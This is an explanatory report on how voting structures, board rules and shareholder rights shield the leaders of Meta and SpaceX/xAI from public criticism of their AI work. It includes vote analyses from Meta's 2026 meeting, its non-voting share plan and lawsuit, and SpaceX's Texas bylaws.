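# Founder control and exposure to public criticism at Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

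## How public criticism reaches the people who control an AI company

Corporate control is the power to choose the people who run a company and to overrule them. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have arranged this control in very different ways, which affects how much a chief executive has to care when outsiders say the company is taking reckless risks. If critics accuse two chief executives of releasing a model before testing it properly, one may lose the job over it while the other keeps the job for as long as he likes, even if the complaint is equally sound in both cases. The outcome depends on whether anyone who takes the complaint seriously has power over the chief executive. A leader has some exposure to criticism if such a person exists, and has insulation from it if he can disregard critics without losing his post, his votes or his funding.

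The four companies are controlled in different ways. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, develops AI under its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares carry extra votes. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 and listed on the stock market that June. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a for-profit business controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the trustees of a Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the directors, and the co-founders hold a special share that lets them decide most other shareholder questions.

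To change anything at an AI company, a public critic has to persuade someone who can remove or outvote the leader, withhold money, or go to court. Failing that, the critic has to persuade the leader. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, and they know of no laboratory that has described who outside it could. Governments are a partial exception, since a regulator can act on a company regardless of who holds the votes. Everyone else has to work through people with standing inside the company, and company law largely determines who those people are.

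### Shareholders, directors and chief executives

Shareholders own a company, but most have very little to do with running it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets policy and oversees the work. The board needs shareholders' approval only for fundamental acts such as changing the charter, the founding document that fixes the rights of each kind of share. *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a legal text, calls this the traditional pattern. Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, has put it into statute. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs its management unless the charter provides otherwise, and the bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen.

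Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director, usually without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause. If the charter lets one class of shares elect its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. This last rule allows a company to give control of a board majority to someone who owns almost none of the company.

Shareholders ordinarily cannot appoint or dismiss a company's officers without going through the board. *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a majority stockholder's attempt to appoint officers directly. So a person with most of the votes who wants a new chief executive must first replace the directors, and the new directors must then make the change. A chief executive who holds most of the votes himself is therefore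 safe, because although the directors have the legal power to dismiss him, he can replace them. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, describes this as the usual arrangement. SpaceX departs from it by tying Musk's removal directly to shares that he controls. A critical letter from fund overseers, reported by Fortune (2026), says he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

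### Votes without ownership

A share normally combines voting rights with economic rights, a claim on the company's profits and value. A charter can separate the two by giving some shares more votes than others, which lawyers call a dual-class structure even when there are more than two classes. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the founder holds 10. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, with 10% of the economic rights. If the special shares carry *k* votes each, a founder who holds all of them needs just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the company's shares to win every ordinary vote, or a little over 9% with ten votes a share.

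Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered the company's shares to the public, describes a structure that fully separates voting power from economic ownership. The trust's share carries the right to elect directors but no claim on profits. Class N stock, held mostly by strategic business partners, has the full economic claim but no votes except where the law requires them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

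A controller is a person or body with enough votes to decide shareholder matters alone. Stock-exchange rules treat a listed company as a controlled company when one person, group or company holds a majority of its votes, and excuse it from some requirements for independent directors. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX announced that it would have this status and intended to use the exemptions. Anthropic has the same status, according to its filing. Neither the exchange's label nor the actual share rights match a division of the four companies into those led by founders (Meta and xAI) and those led by missions (OpenAI and Anthropic).

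### Votes, money and persuasion

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys nine kinds of actor who can influence how a company handles AI, from managers and staff to the media and governments. According to the paper, investors can complain to management, vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares or sue.

Critics' most visible route is voting on shareholder resolutions. A shareholder proposal is an investor's request that goes to a vote at the annual meeting. It is usually not binding, and its wording tends to reflect this. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces one proposal at Meta, which would have shareholders "request that our Board take all practicable steps" towards one vote per share. Public officials also use this route, because states invest money. In April 2026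 the Illinois State Treasurer (2026) wrote to Meta's other shareholders, urging them to back a proposal that the company report voting results separately for each class of share.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum note that companies often follow shareholder proposals, and that even defeated ones can influence management. At a company with a controlling shareholder, however, proposals need that shareholder's support. Investors who wanted a committee on societal risk at Alphabet, Google's parent, failed partly because the founders, who held most of the votes, did not back it. Replacing directors is harder still, with or without a controlling shareholder. Activist investors across all industries launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won 76 board seats. Shareholders may therefore pose less of a threat than their legal powers suggest, even to a chief executive with no special shares.

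Staff can sometimes succeed where shareholders cannot. In 2018 someone, probably a Google employee, leaked the company's work on Project Maven, a US military project to classify drone video with AI. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and management withdrew from the project. Google's founders could defeat any shareholder proposal, and the employees had almost no votes, but the company would have struggled to replace them. Cihon, Schuett and Baum attributed much of AI workers' influence to a shortage of people with their skills, which they warned might not last. Employee pressure did not always work at the time. About 6,000 Amazon employees asked their company to stop supplying AI for oil extraction, and there was a shareholder resolution to the same effect, but Amazon continued.

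Amazon's facial recognition business shows how hard it can be to tell which form of pressure changed a company's policy. In 2018, hundreds of employees asked management to stop selling the technology to police, but management refused. Shareholders then proposed in 2019 that the board prohibit sales to government agencies, and in 2020 that it commission an independent study. Amazon tried to block the vote, but the US securities regulator stopped it from doing so, and the resolutions failed. Later in 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would no longer sell facial recognition to police forces, and Amazon and then Microsoft followed. Public anger and IBM's example seem to have persuaded Amazon's leaders, though each company might have acted without the others.

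Even a founder who holds every vote in a company cannot make anyone buy its next issue of shares, and frontier AI needs a great deal of capital. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic would probably spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burned billions. This need for money gives funders leverage, but that helps a safety critic only if the funders want more caution, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think that most of this capital comes from investors who are betting on speed.

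### Who can go to court

Shareholders who believe that directors or officers have wronged the company can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages normally go to the company. Such a suit is a poor way to contest whether a model was safe to release, because Delaware's courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* presents this deference as central to the state's corporate law. Evidence that a director had a conflict of interest generally helps a plaintiff more than evidence of a bad decision.

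OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a form that looks more promising for critics. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of these for-profit companies must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. But under the same statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% means $10 billion of stock. Once the company lists, one or more critics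 who together own $2 million of shares can sue.

Such suits are hard to win, because a director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the first written decision to apply these rules to a change of control. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, accepted a rescue in 2025 that let two of its lenders raise their combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have pursued the best price, as directors of an ordinary company must when control changes hands. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in July 2026. It held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to pursue price alone, and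 that the statute protected the independent committee that had approved the deal.

The plaintiffs in that case wanted more money for shareholders and did not argue that the directors had neglected the public benefit. The ruling therefore shows that benefit status can protect against investors' claims, but it gives little encouragement to anyone hoping to use that status on the public's behalf. Judged by who can enforce each of them, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation seems to matter more than Anthropic's benefit status, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called the benefit status the bigger deal.

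A charity has no shareholders, and its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general are the main enforcers of this duty. Members of the public normally cannot sue, but they can complain to the attorney general, who in most states is elected and so has a reason to listen. Critics of OpenAI, which a charity controls, may therefore find an ally who can act without owning shares or sitting on the board.

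A purpose trust holds property for a purpose instead of for named people, and need not be a charity. Since it has no beneficiary who could sue, the document that creates it usually has to name someone to enforce it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that such a trust could hold a "golden share" in an AI company, which could outvote all other shares. A committee of randomly selected citizens or stakeholders' representatives would be in charge. Anthropic's trust is similar, but without the public selection.

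### Insulation from investors and insulation from critics

One reasonable argument for freeing an AI company's leader from shareholder control is that holding back a model for another two months of testing costs money, and a chief executive whom investors can dismiss after a bad year may not dare to do it. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, points out that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar voting power to fund investments that took a decade to pay off. Tian also finds many cases where such power entrenched failure.

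In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) respond to investors who see Musk's freedom as an advantage. Investors can believe that he is the best person to make the company valuable, they argue, without knowing how he will divide that value between himself and everyone else. He also may not be the best person in twenty years. He can sell most of his stake and keep control, and nothing obliges him to give the company any particular share of his time. Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned with shareholders' money, but their first point also applies to safety, since confidence in a leader's long-term vision is no reason to expect him to use his freedom to be cautious.

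Voting control usually insulates a company's leader from both market pressure and public criticism. An investor who wants faster growth and a pension fund that wants an independent safety review put their requests on the same ballot, and a leader with enough votes can defeat either. This protects the public when the leader is more careful than the market, but it removes one of the few ways of correcting a leader who is less careful.

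If the power to dismiss the leader sits with people who have no money at stake, such as a charity's directors or a trust's trustees, investors cannot force the leader to act, but critics still have someone to persuade. How well this works depends on whether those people are well informed and willing to act, and whether the leader can remove them first. In an open letter quoted by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, some AI workers wrote that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this. They counted current and former employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat any power to stop a company as unproven until somebody has used or tested it.

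## Shares with extra votes: how Mark Zuckerberg outvotes Meta's other owners

Meta's Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, holds nearly all the Class B shares, which give him about 61% of the total vote, enough to choose the whole board. Other investors can still put proposals on the ballot at the annual meeting. Because Meta publishes the vote counts, anyone can work out what those investors wanted and whether Zuckerberg's votes made the difference.

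### From 13% of the shares to 61% of the votes

Suppose that shares with *k* votes each make up a fraction *b* of a company's stock, and that every other share has one vote. The high-vote shares then have this fraction of all the votes:

*kb* / (*kb* + 1 − *b*)

With ten votes a share, this passes one half when *b* is about 9.1%.

Published figures for Zuckerberg's stake differ slightly. Behar (2026), in *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion*, puts it at 13%. The investors who proposed equal voting rights at Meta in 2026 put it at 14%, according to the text PRI reproduces. With ten votes a share, the formula turns 13% of the stock into 59.9% of the votes, and 14% into 61.9%. The true figure lies between the two. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, puts his voting power at the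 May 2026 meeting at 60.8%, which corresponds to a stake of about 13.4%. The formula fits Meta well because hardly anyone else owns Class B stock. A founder who shared the high-vote stock with early investors would have less power than the formula gives.

Zuckerberg has more votes than he needs to hold a majority. If he sold Class B shares and the buyers received one vote for each, he could sell nearly a third of his holding before losing his majority, which would happen when his stake fell to about 9.1% of the company.

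### How the other shareholders voted in May 2026

Zuckerberg votes on shareholder proposals like everyone else, so the reported result mixes his opinion with that of the other owners. To separate them, let *F* be the votes for a proposal, *A* the votes against it and *Z* the votes that Zuckerberg holds. If he cast all of his votes against, then support among everyone else, known as the unaffiliated vote, is:

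*F* / (*F* + *A* − *Z*)

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists the votes for (*F*) and against (*A*) every proposal at the annual meeting of 27 May 2026. In *Meta AGM Results*, the newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov took the number of Zuckerberg's votes (*Z*), 3,418,879,127, from the proxy statement, which Meta sends to shareholders before a meeting. On the proposal to give every share one vote, Meta counted 1,312,681,056 votes for and 3,647,675,248 against, so reported support was 26.5%. Subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from those against leaves 228,796,121 and raises support to 85.2%.

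Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes on that proposal. He holds 61% of all votes, but his share of those cast was higher because many other shareholders did not vote. If every other voter had supported a proposal he opposed at that meeting, it would still have received only about 31%. If such a proposal received more than roughly 15.5%, most of the other votes were in favour.

The table applies the formula to all ten shareholder proposals. Its last column instead shows what would have happened if Zuckerberg had voted against each proposal with one vote per share. It assumes that all his votes come from Class B stock.

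| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Support as reported | Without Zuckerberg's votes | If every share had one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% | 71.4% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| Voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% | 53.0% |
| Report on AI data oversight | 10.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Report on climate commitments | 6.9% | 22.3% | 18.2% |
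| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate | 6.6% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| Report on child safety in executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Report on the H-1B visa programme | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated three proposals that most other voters supported, all concerning shareholders' rights. The proposal for equal votes asked the board to phase out the extra votes within seven years, or on another timetable it could justify. Its sponsors claimed that the 2025 version had 88% support among outside shareholders. But the plan required a charter change, so even if the board had agreed, Zuckerberg would have had to vote to give up his extra votes.

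Outside support was lower for the proposal that Meta publish vote results by share class, which the Illinois treasurer had urged other investors to back. Glass Lewis describes that support as close to a majority, while the formula gives almost 65%. Glass Lewis may have counted shares whose owners did not vote. With those shares included, the votes in favour were about 45% of all the votes that Zuckerberg did not hold.

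Many of the same shareholders evidently wanted more power over Meta but still wanted Zuckerberg to run it. About 79% of the outside vote supported him as a director. John Elkann, who attended about 70% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, got only 44.6%. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee responsible for pay and governance, got 56.3%. Zuckerberg's votes lifted the reported figures to 82.7% for Elkann and 86.4% for Alford.

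### Most investors voted against the AI proposals

The proposals about AI and child safety would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. They would also have failed if every share had carried one vote and shareholders had voted the same way. The most popular proposal asked Meta to assess the risks, including those to the public, of using outside data unethically or improperly in developing its AI. It won about a third of the outside vote. Roughly a fifth supported the assessment of how Meta's chatbots handle personal data, and about a ninth supported the report on linking executives' pay to child safety.

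The formula removes only Zuckerberg's votes and leaves in those of other directors and executives. If these insiders tend to vote with management, independent support was somewhat higher than the table suggests, but this cannot explain the defeats. For the AI data proposal to have won a majority of independent votes, insiders other than Zuckerberg would have had to cast about 524 million of the votes against it, which is more than all the votes in favour.

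Unlike Meta, Amazon gives every share one vote. According to Glass Lewis, the best-supported AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta in 2026 was one at Amazon, on whether data centres and AI would keep the company from meeting its climate targets, which got 18.4%. A similar proposal at Meta got 6.9%, but would have got about 18.2% with one vote per share. Meta's voting structure seems to explain the gap between the reported results, but the weak support at both companies seems to come from the investors themselves.

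That support has also been shrinking. AI proposals at the three companies averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board on AI unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Some of the proposals were also unusual. One at Amazon, for an advisory council on AI to represent workers, got 0.001%.

As You Sow, a shareholder group run by Behar, filed proposals about abuse on Facebook for five years in a row. Behar writes that its 2021 proposal on content governance got 19% of the vote as reported, but 63.1% of the independent vote. The two figures are at least consistent with each other, since they imply that Zuckerberg cast about 70% of the votes, close to his 69% in 2026. If Behar's count is right, most outside shareholders did back this earlier request about harm to users, and Zuckerberg's votes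 defeated it.

Behar goes further and argues that by overriding the other shareholders, Zuckerberg helped cause the harms to children over which Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion. The vote alone cannot support that conclusion, because the board could have ignored the proposal even if it had passed, and no one can know whether a majority would have persuaded the directors to act in time.

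### Raising money with shares that have no votes

In May 2026, managers forecast to Meta's board that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, perhaps starting that autumn, mainly to pay for AI (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Zuckerberg told a committee of directors that he would not support a large stock sale that reduced his voting power. Meta's solution was a new, non-voting Class C share.

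Meta has a little over 2.5 billion shares, which carry about 5.6 billion votes. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, roughly its value in late 2026, the company would have to sell about 250 million new shares to raise $150 billion. If it sold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, Zuckerberg's share of the vote would drop from 60.8% to about 58.2%. Selling Class C shares instead would leave it at 60.8%. Either way, his claim on the company's profits would fall from about 13.4% to 12.2%.

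In this example, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A voting shares to bring him down to half of the votes. That is nearly half as many shares as it already has, and they would be worth around $700 billion if the price held up. Fundraising on the scale of the forecasts could have come close to this, especially if he was selling his own stock at the same time. But by Rijo's account, he objected to losing any voting power in a large raise, even before his majority was at stake.

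Other shareholders had no say in the decision. The board approved the plan on 19 October 2026, and a day later seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, which together held 56.1% of the votes, gave their written consent, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). Delaware law allows shareholders to approve a measure in writing without a meeting, and no other approval was necessary. Meta notified the remaining shareholders that there would be no meeting and that they should not send in votes. Five months earlier, about 85% of the outside vote had supported the proposal for equal voting rights.

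Under the plan, shareholders keep their existing votes and are due to receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own. The directors said Meta could use the new stock to raise capital, pay employees and buy other companies without diluting existing shareholders' votes. They wanted to act before rivals had raised the available money, although the committee acknowledged that Meta had enough for its current needs. Investors who buy Class C stock cannot use it to vote against Zuckerberg, but they can still refuse to pay the asking price, or sell if they lose confidence in him.

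### What Zuckerberg can sell

The new Class C shares also let Zuckerberg sell part of his stake without giving up votes. *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) links the plan to Proposition 40, a proposed state tax on billionaires that Californians were about to vote on. Zuckerberg could sell Class C shares to pay the tax.

A special committee of three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, negotiated with Zuckerberg over eight months and met 33 times. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) describes the talks from a complaint that draws partly on Meta's own filing. In August Zuckerberg asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, as well as a pay package. The committee called this "excessive". It offered a dividend of Class C stock, just large enough to cover his tax bill, that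 Meta would pay only if the tax passed. They settled on one new share for each existing share, with limits on his sales.

Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the contract that sets those limits, the Founder Alignment Agreement between Zuckerberg and the company. He may sell 20% of his Class C shares freely. The other 80% are "stapled" to his voting stock. For each stapled share he sells, he must generally also sell a Class A or Class B share, or convert a Class B share into a Class A share, which loses him nine votes. If he breaks this rule and does not correct the breach, the contract treats a corresponding number of his Class B shares as converted.

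Meta releases another 2.5% of Zuckerberg's original Class C shares from the restriction at the end of each quarter in which he has worked full-time as a senior executive or executive chair. At this rate, releasing all the stapled shares takes 32 quarters, or eight years. He does not forfeit shares if he steps back, but quarters in which he does not qualify do not count toward the 32.

The agreement slows but does not prevent the separation of votes from ownership. Zuckerberg would receive about 340 million Class C shares. He could immediately sell the unrestricted 20%, which the plaintiffs value at about $23.8 billion, without losing any votes. He could also immediately sell around 135 million stapled shares, converting the same number of Class B shares, and still have just over half of the votes. Together, these sales would cover nearly 60% of his new stock.

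After eight years, Zuckerberg could sell all of his Class C stock without converting any shares. He would then own about 6.7% of Meta and still cast 60.8% of the votes, assuming that Meta had issued no other shares by then and that a Class C share has the same economic rights as a Class A share. Further Class C dividends could widen the gap between his ownership and his voting power, but Meta will pay them only if its share price reaches what the board calls extraordinary targets.

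The directors argue that Zuckerberg's large holding ties his interests so closely to those of other shareholders that Meta doesn't need to pay him a salary or grant him stock. That argument weakens if he sells much of his Class C stock. The agreement gives him a reason to stay in charge for eight years but does not require him to keep any particular stake.

### The suit in Delaware

On 27 October 2026, two Steamfitters union pension funds and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and the rest of the board in Delaware's Court of Chancery. They brought a class action on behalf of the Class A shareholders, not a derivative suit. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching the duties a controlling shareholder owes other shareholders, and the directors of approving unfair terms.

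The plaintiffs say that the special committee was not independent of Zuckerberg. They point out that Xu had given at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax, and say that Zuckerberg "bullied" the three directors by threatening to block any issue of voting stock and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty, because the tax would apply to anyone who had lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Meta replies that all the committee's members were independent directors and that the board unanimously approved its recommendation. In May, before they knew the terms of the deal, outside shareholders had shown little distrust of the three, giving Songhurst 97% of their votes, Kimmitt about 91% and Xu about 72%.

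Meta wanted a full trial before the plan took effect on 19 January 2027. The court refused and set a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Meta then agreed not to issue any Class C shares during the litigation. *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta … Can Shield Zuckerberg’s Voting Power* (Scott, 2026) reports that the case now combines ten lawsuits and will go to trial in April 2027. The amended charter, which creates the Class C shares, will still take effect on 19 January (Dobler, 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*).

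The plaintiffs have some reason for hope, because the same court recently blocked a restructuring that would have preserved the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the judge has since allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate review. A victory over Meta would stop Zuckerberg from selling non-voting stock on these terms, but he would keep his current 61% of the votes. The plaintiffs are also not asking the court to judge how Meta develops AI. But their lawsuit has already delayed the plan, which none of the outside votes in May could have done.

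### Who may put a question on the ballot

Shareholder votes like those of May 2026 depend on a federal rule that the government is trying to abolish. Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the materials it sends out before its annual meeting, so an investor can put a question to all the other owners without paying to contact them. On 16 September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed to rescind the rule. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether investors could make proposals.

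The SEC argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that Rule 14a-8 goes beyond the powers Congress gave the agency. It also thinks that the original reasons for the rule have weakened, and that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing their own. It estimates that rescission would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. In *Lobby Day* (2026), McRitchie, a shareholder advocate campaigning against the change, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. McRitchie cites research in which companies' shares rose by an extra 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. Meta's investors can't get that benefit while Zuckerberg votes against such proposals, so they mainly gain a public count of their disagreement.

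The SEC also wants to change the voting on proposals that a company leaves out of its materials but investors raise at the meeting anyway. Most shareholders vote in advance, by authorising management to cast their votes. Under the amendment, management could use these votes against such a proposal unless the shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it. This would make the results at a company like Meta harder to interpret, since the votes of investors who had expressed no opinion could be counted with management's.

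In November 2025, SEC staff already stopped answering most companies that ask whether they may exclude a shareholder proposal. In 2025 Amazon asked to exclude twelve proposals, and the staff agreed about five. In 2026 it sought to exclude seven, and none of them came to a vote. Meta did not try to exclude any that year, so its shareholders had ten to vote on. If the rule is repealed, Meta's shareholders may have to rely on its bylaws for the right to make proposals. McRitchie warns that boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders. At Meta, a shareholder vote would be little protection anyway, since Zuckerberg would decide it.

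As of early December 2026, the rule is still in force. The public comment period closed on 20 November, and McRitchie expects the commission could hold its final vote before the 2027 annual meetings. Opponents may then sue, and experts quoted in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) think a lawsuit could put the repeal on hold.

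## Private ownership and a founder who cannot be removed: xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and kept it private for about three years, so he could turn away investors likely to cause trouble. The rule that puts shareholder proposals on Meta's ballot did not apply, because it covers only companies with shares registered with the SEC. xAI also did not have to publish quarterly accounts or list the risks its managers saw in Grok. Its stock had no market price, so a scandal could not visibly cost its owners money.

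Investors in private companies have some power, since they often negotiate rights to information or a say over large transactions, and they can refuse to invest more money. But critics can't easily find out what those investors have negotiated, and xAI's investors knew that Musk ran the company when they invested.

### From benefit corporation to SpaceX subsidiary

xAI started out in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. In August 2025 CNBC reported that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own charitable mission. Outside critics lost little legal power, since the public generally cannot enforce a benefit corporation's purpose. But it took more than a year for the change to reach the news.

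In March 2025 xAI bought X Holdings, which owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk was on both sides of both deals. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its listing, accounts for them as transactions between companies under common control. All three companies were private, so investors who disliked the terms had no public meeting at which to object.

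Joining SpaceX also made xAI less dependent on investors who wanted to back an AI company. xAI had lost money since it began, and it could now draw on the funds of a business with rockets, satellites and government contracts. But with X and xAI included, SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026.

### How Musk came to hold 82% of the votes

SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Published figures for Musk's voting power range from 79% to 85%, mainly because they include different shares.

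| Musk's share of the votes | When | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | Press reports, spring 2026 | Apparently neither his unearned shares nor his options |
| 85.1% | Before the offering | Unearned shares and options |
| 84.4% | After the offering | Unearned shares and options |
| 82.4% | After the offering | Unearned shares only |
| 82.3% | After the banks bought extra shares | Unearned shares only |

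The unearned shares come from two pay awards. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion Class B shares. He earns them in stages as the company reaches market values of up to $7.5 trillion, but only if it also establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. In March SpaceX replaced an award he had brought from xAI with another 302 million Class B shares, tied to SpaceX's market value and to building data centres in space. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which carry about 13 billion votes, compared with 7.5 billion for all the Class A shares combined.

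Without these awards and his options, Musk would still have had firm control before the offering, with 78.8% of the votes and 42.5% of the stock based on the share counts in the prospectus. Those figures nearly match the 79% and 42% in Fortune's report, so the awards probably explain most of the gap.

The best figure for Musk's share of the votes after the listing is 82.3%, because SpaceX announced that the banks running the sale had used their full option to buy extra shares. Investors in the offering paid about $86 billion for 4.9% of the company and received 1% of the votes.

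Raising more money will hardly weaken Musk's control of SpaceX. The company would have to issue about 42 billion Class A shares to reduce him to half of the votes. That is more than three times the number of shares it now has across all classes, and more than its charter allows. Musk therefore does not need the non-voting stock that Zuckerberg wanted.

### Who can dismiss Musk

Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Class A and Class B shareholders elect the other three together, so Musk decides those seats as well.

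The charter also takes away the board's usual power to dismiss the chief executive. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds 91.6% of the Class B shares.

SpaceX's directors can warn Musk or resign, but they can't dismiss him, even temporarily. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg. He could then replace them and take his job back, but everyone would know the directors had lost confidence in him, and he might have to explain himself to staff and lenders.

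Musk could keep this protection after selling most of his stake. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, so the class would shrink as he sold. Other people hold between 380 million and 480 million Class B shares, depending on the date. Musk could elect five directors and block his own removal with only slightly more Class B shares than they hold. That would be 3% to 4% of the company, compared with the roughly 9% that Zuckerberg needs to outvote everyone else at Meta.

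Once a ban on sales ends 366 days after the offering, Musk could sell every share he fully owns and still choose most of the board. His unearned shares alone would give him about 45% of the general vote. He would have to stay employed at SpaceX to earn them, which gives him another reason to keep the job. The charter has no sunset clause to end the extra votes after a set time or event.

As a controlled company, SpaceX does not need a majority of independent directors, but it says five of its eight directors meet the stock exchange's test for independence. It does use its exemption for the committee that handles pay and nominations. One member is Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm's funds own about 500 million SpaceX shares. The committee's chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, counts as independent under the exchange's rules, although he sits on the board of Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs.

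### Suing and making proposals under Texas law

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A year later Texas passed laws that let listed companies limit shareholders' lawsuits and proposals, and SpaceX wrote those limits into its bylaws.

A shareholder or group must own at least 3% of SpaceX, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. Of the shareholders listed in the prospectus, only Musk and Gracias's funds own that much. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

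A group that did reach 3% would still have to overcome a presumption in Texas law that directors acted in good faith and on proper information. It would then have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. If the board had merely been careless about a dangerous model, the suit would probably fail.

Shareholders do not need to own 3% to bring claims that they were harmed themselves, for example by a false statement that led them to overpay. But the bylaws send nearly all such disputes to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. If another court makes a final ruling refusing to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders may not sue as a class and may combine their cases only if SpaceX agrees.

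The ban on class actions may matter most to small investors. Someone who lost $20 a share on 1,000 shares has lost $20,000, and bringing a case could easily cost more than that. A class action makes such claims worth bringing by pooling thousands of them. SpaceX warns that arbitration could cost a shareholder with a small claim more than they might recover.

Courts may not enforce parts of this arrangement. Federal law lets only federal courts hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, which covers most investor fraud. SpaceX thinks shareholders can waive this rule and that the Texas court can hear the claims, but concedes that its position is untested.

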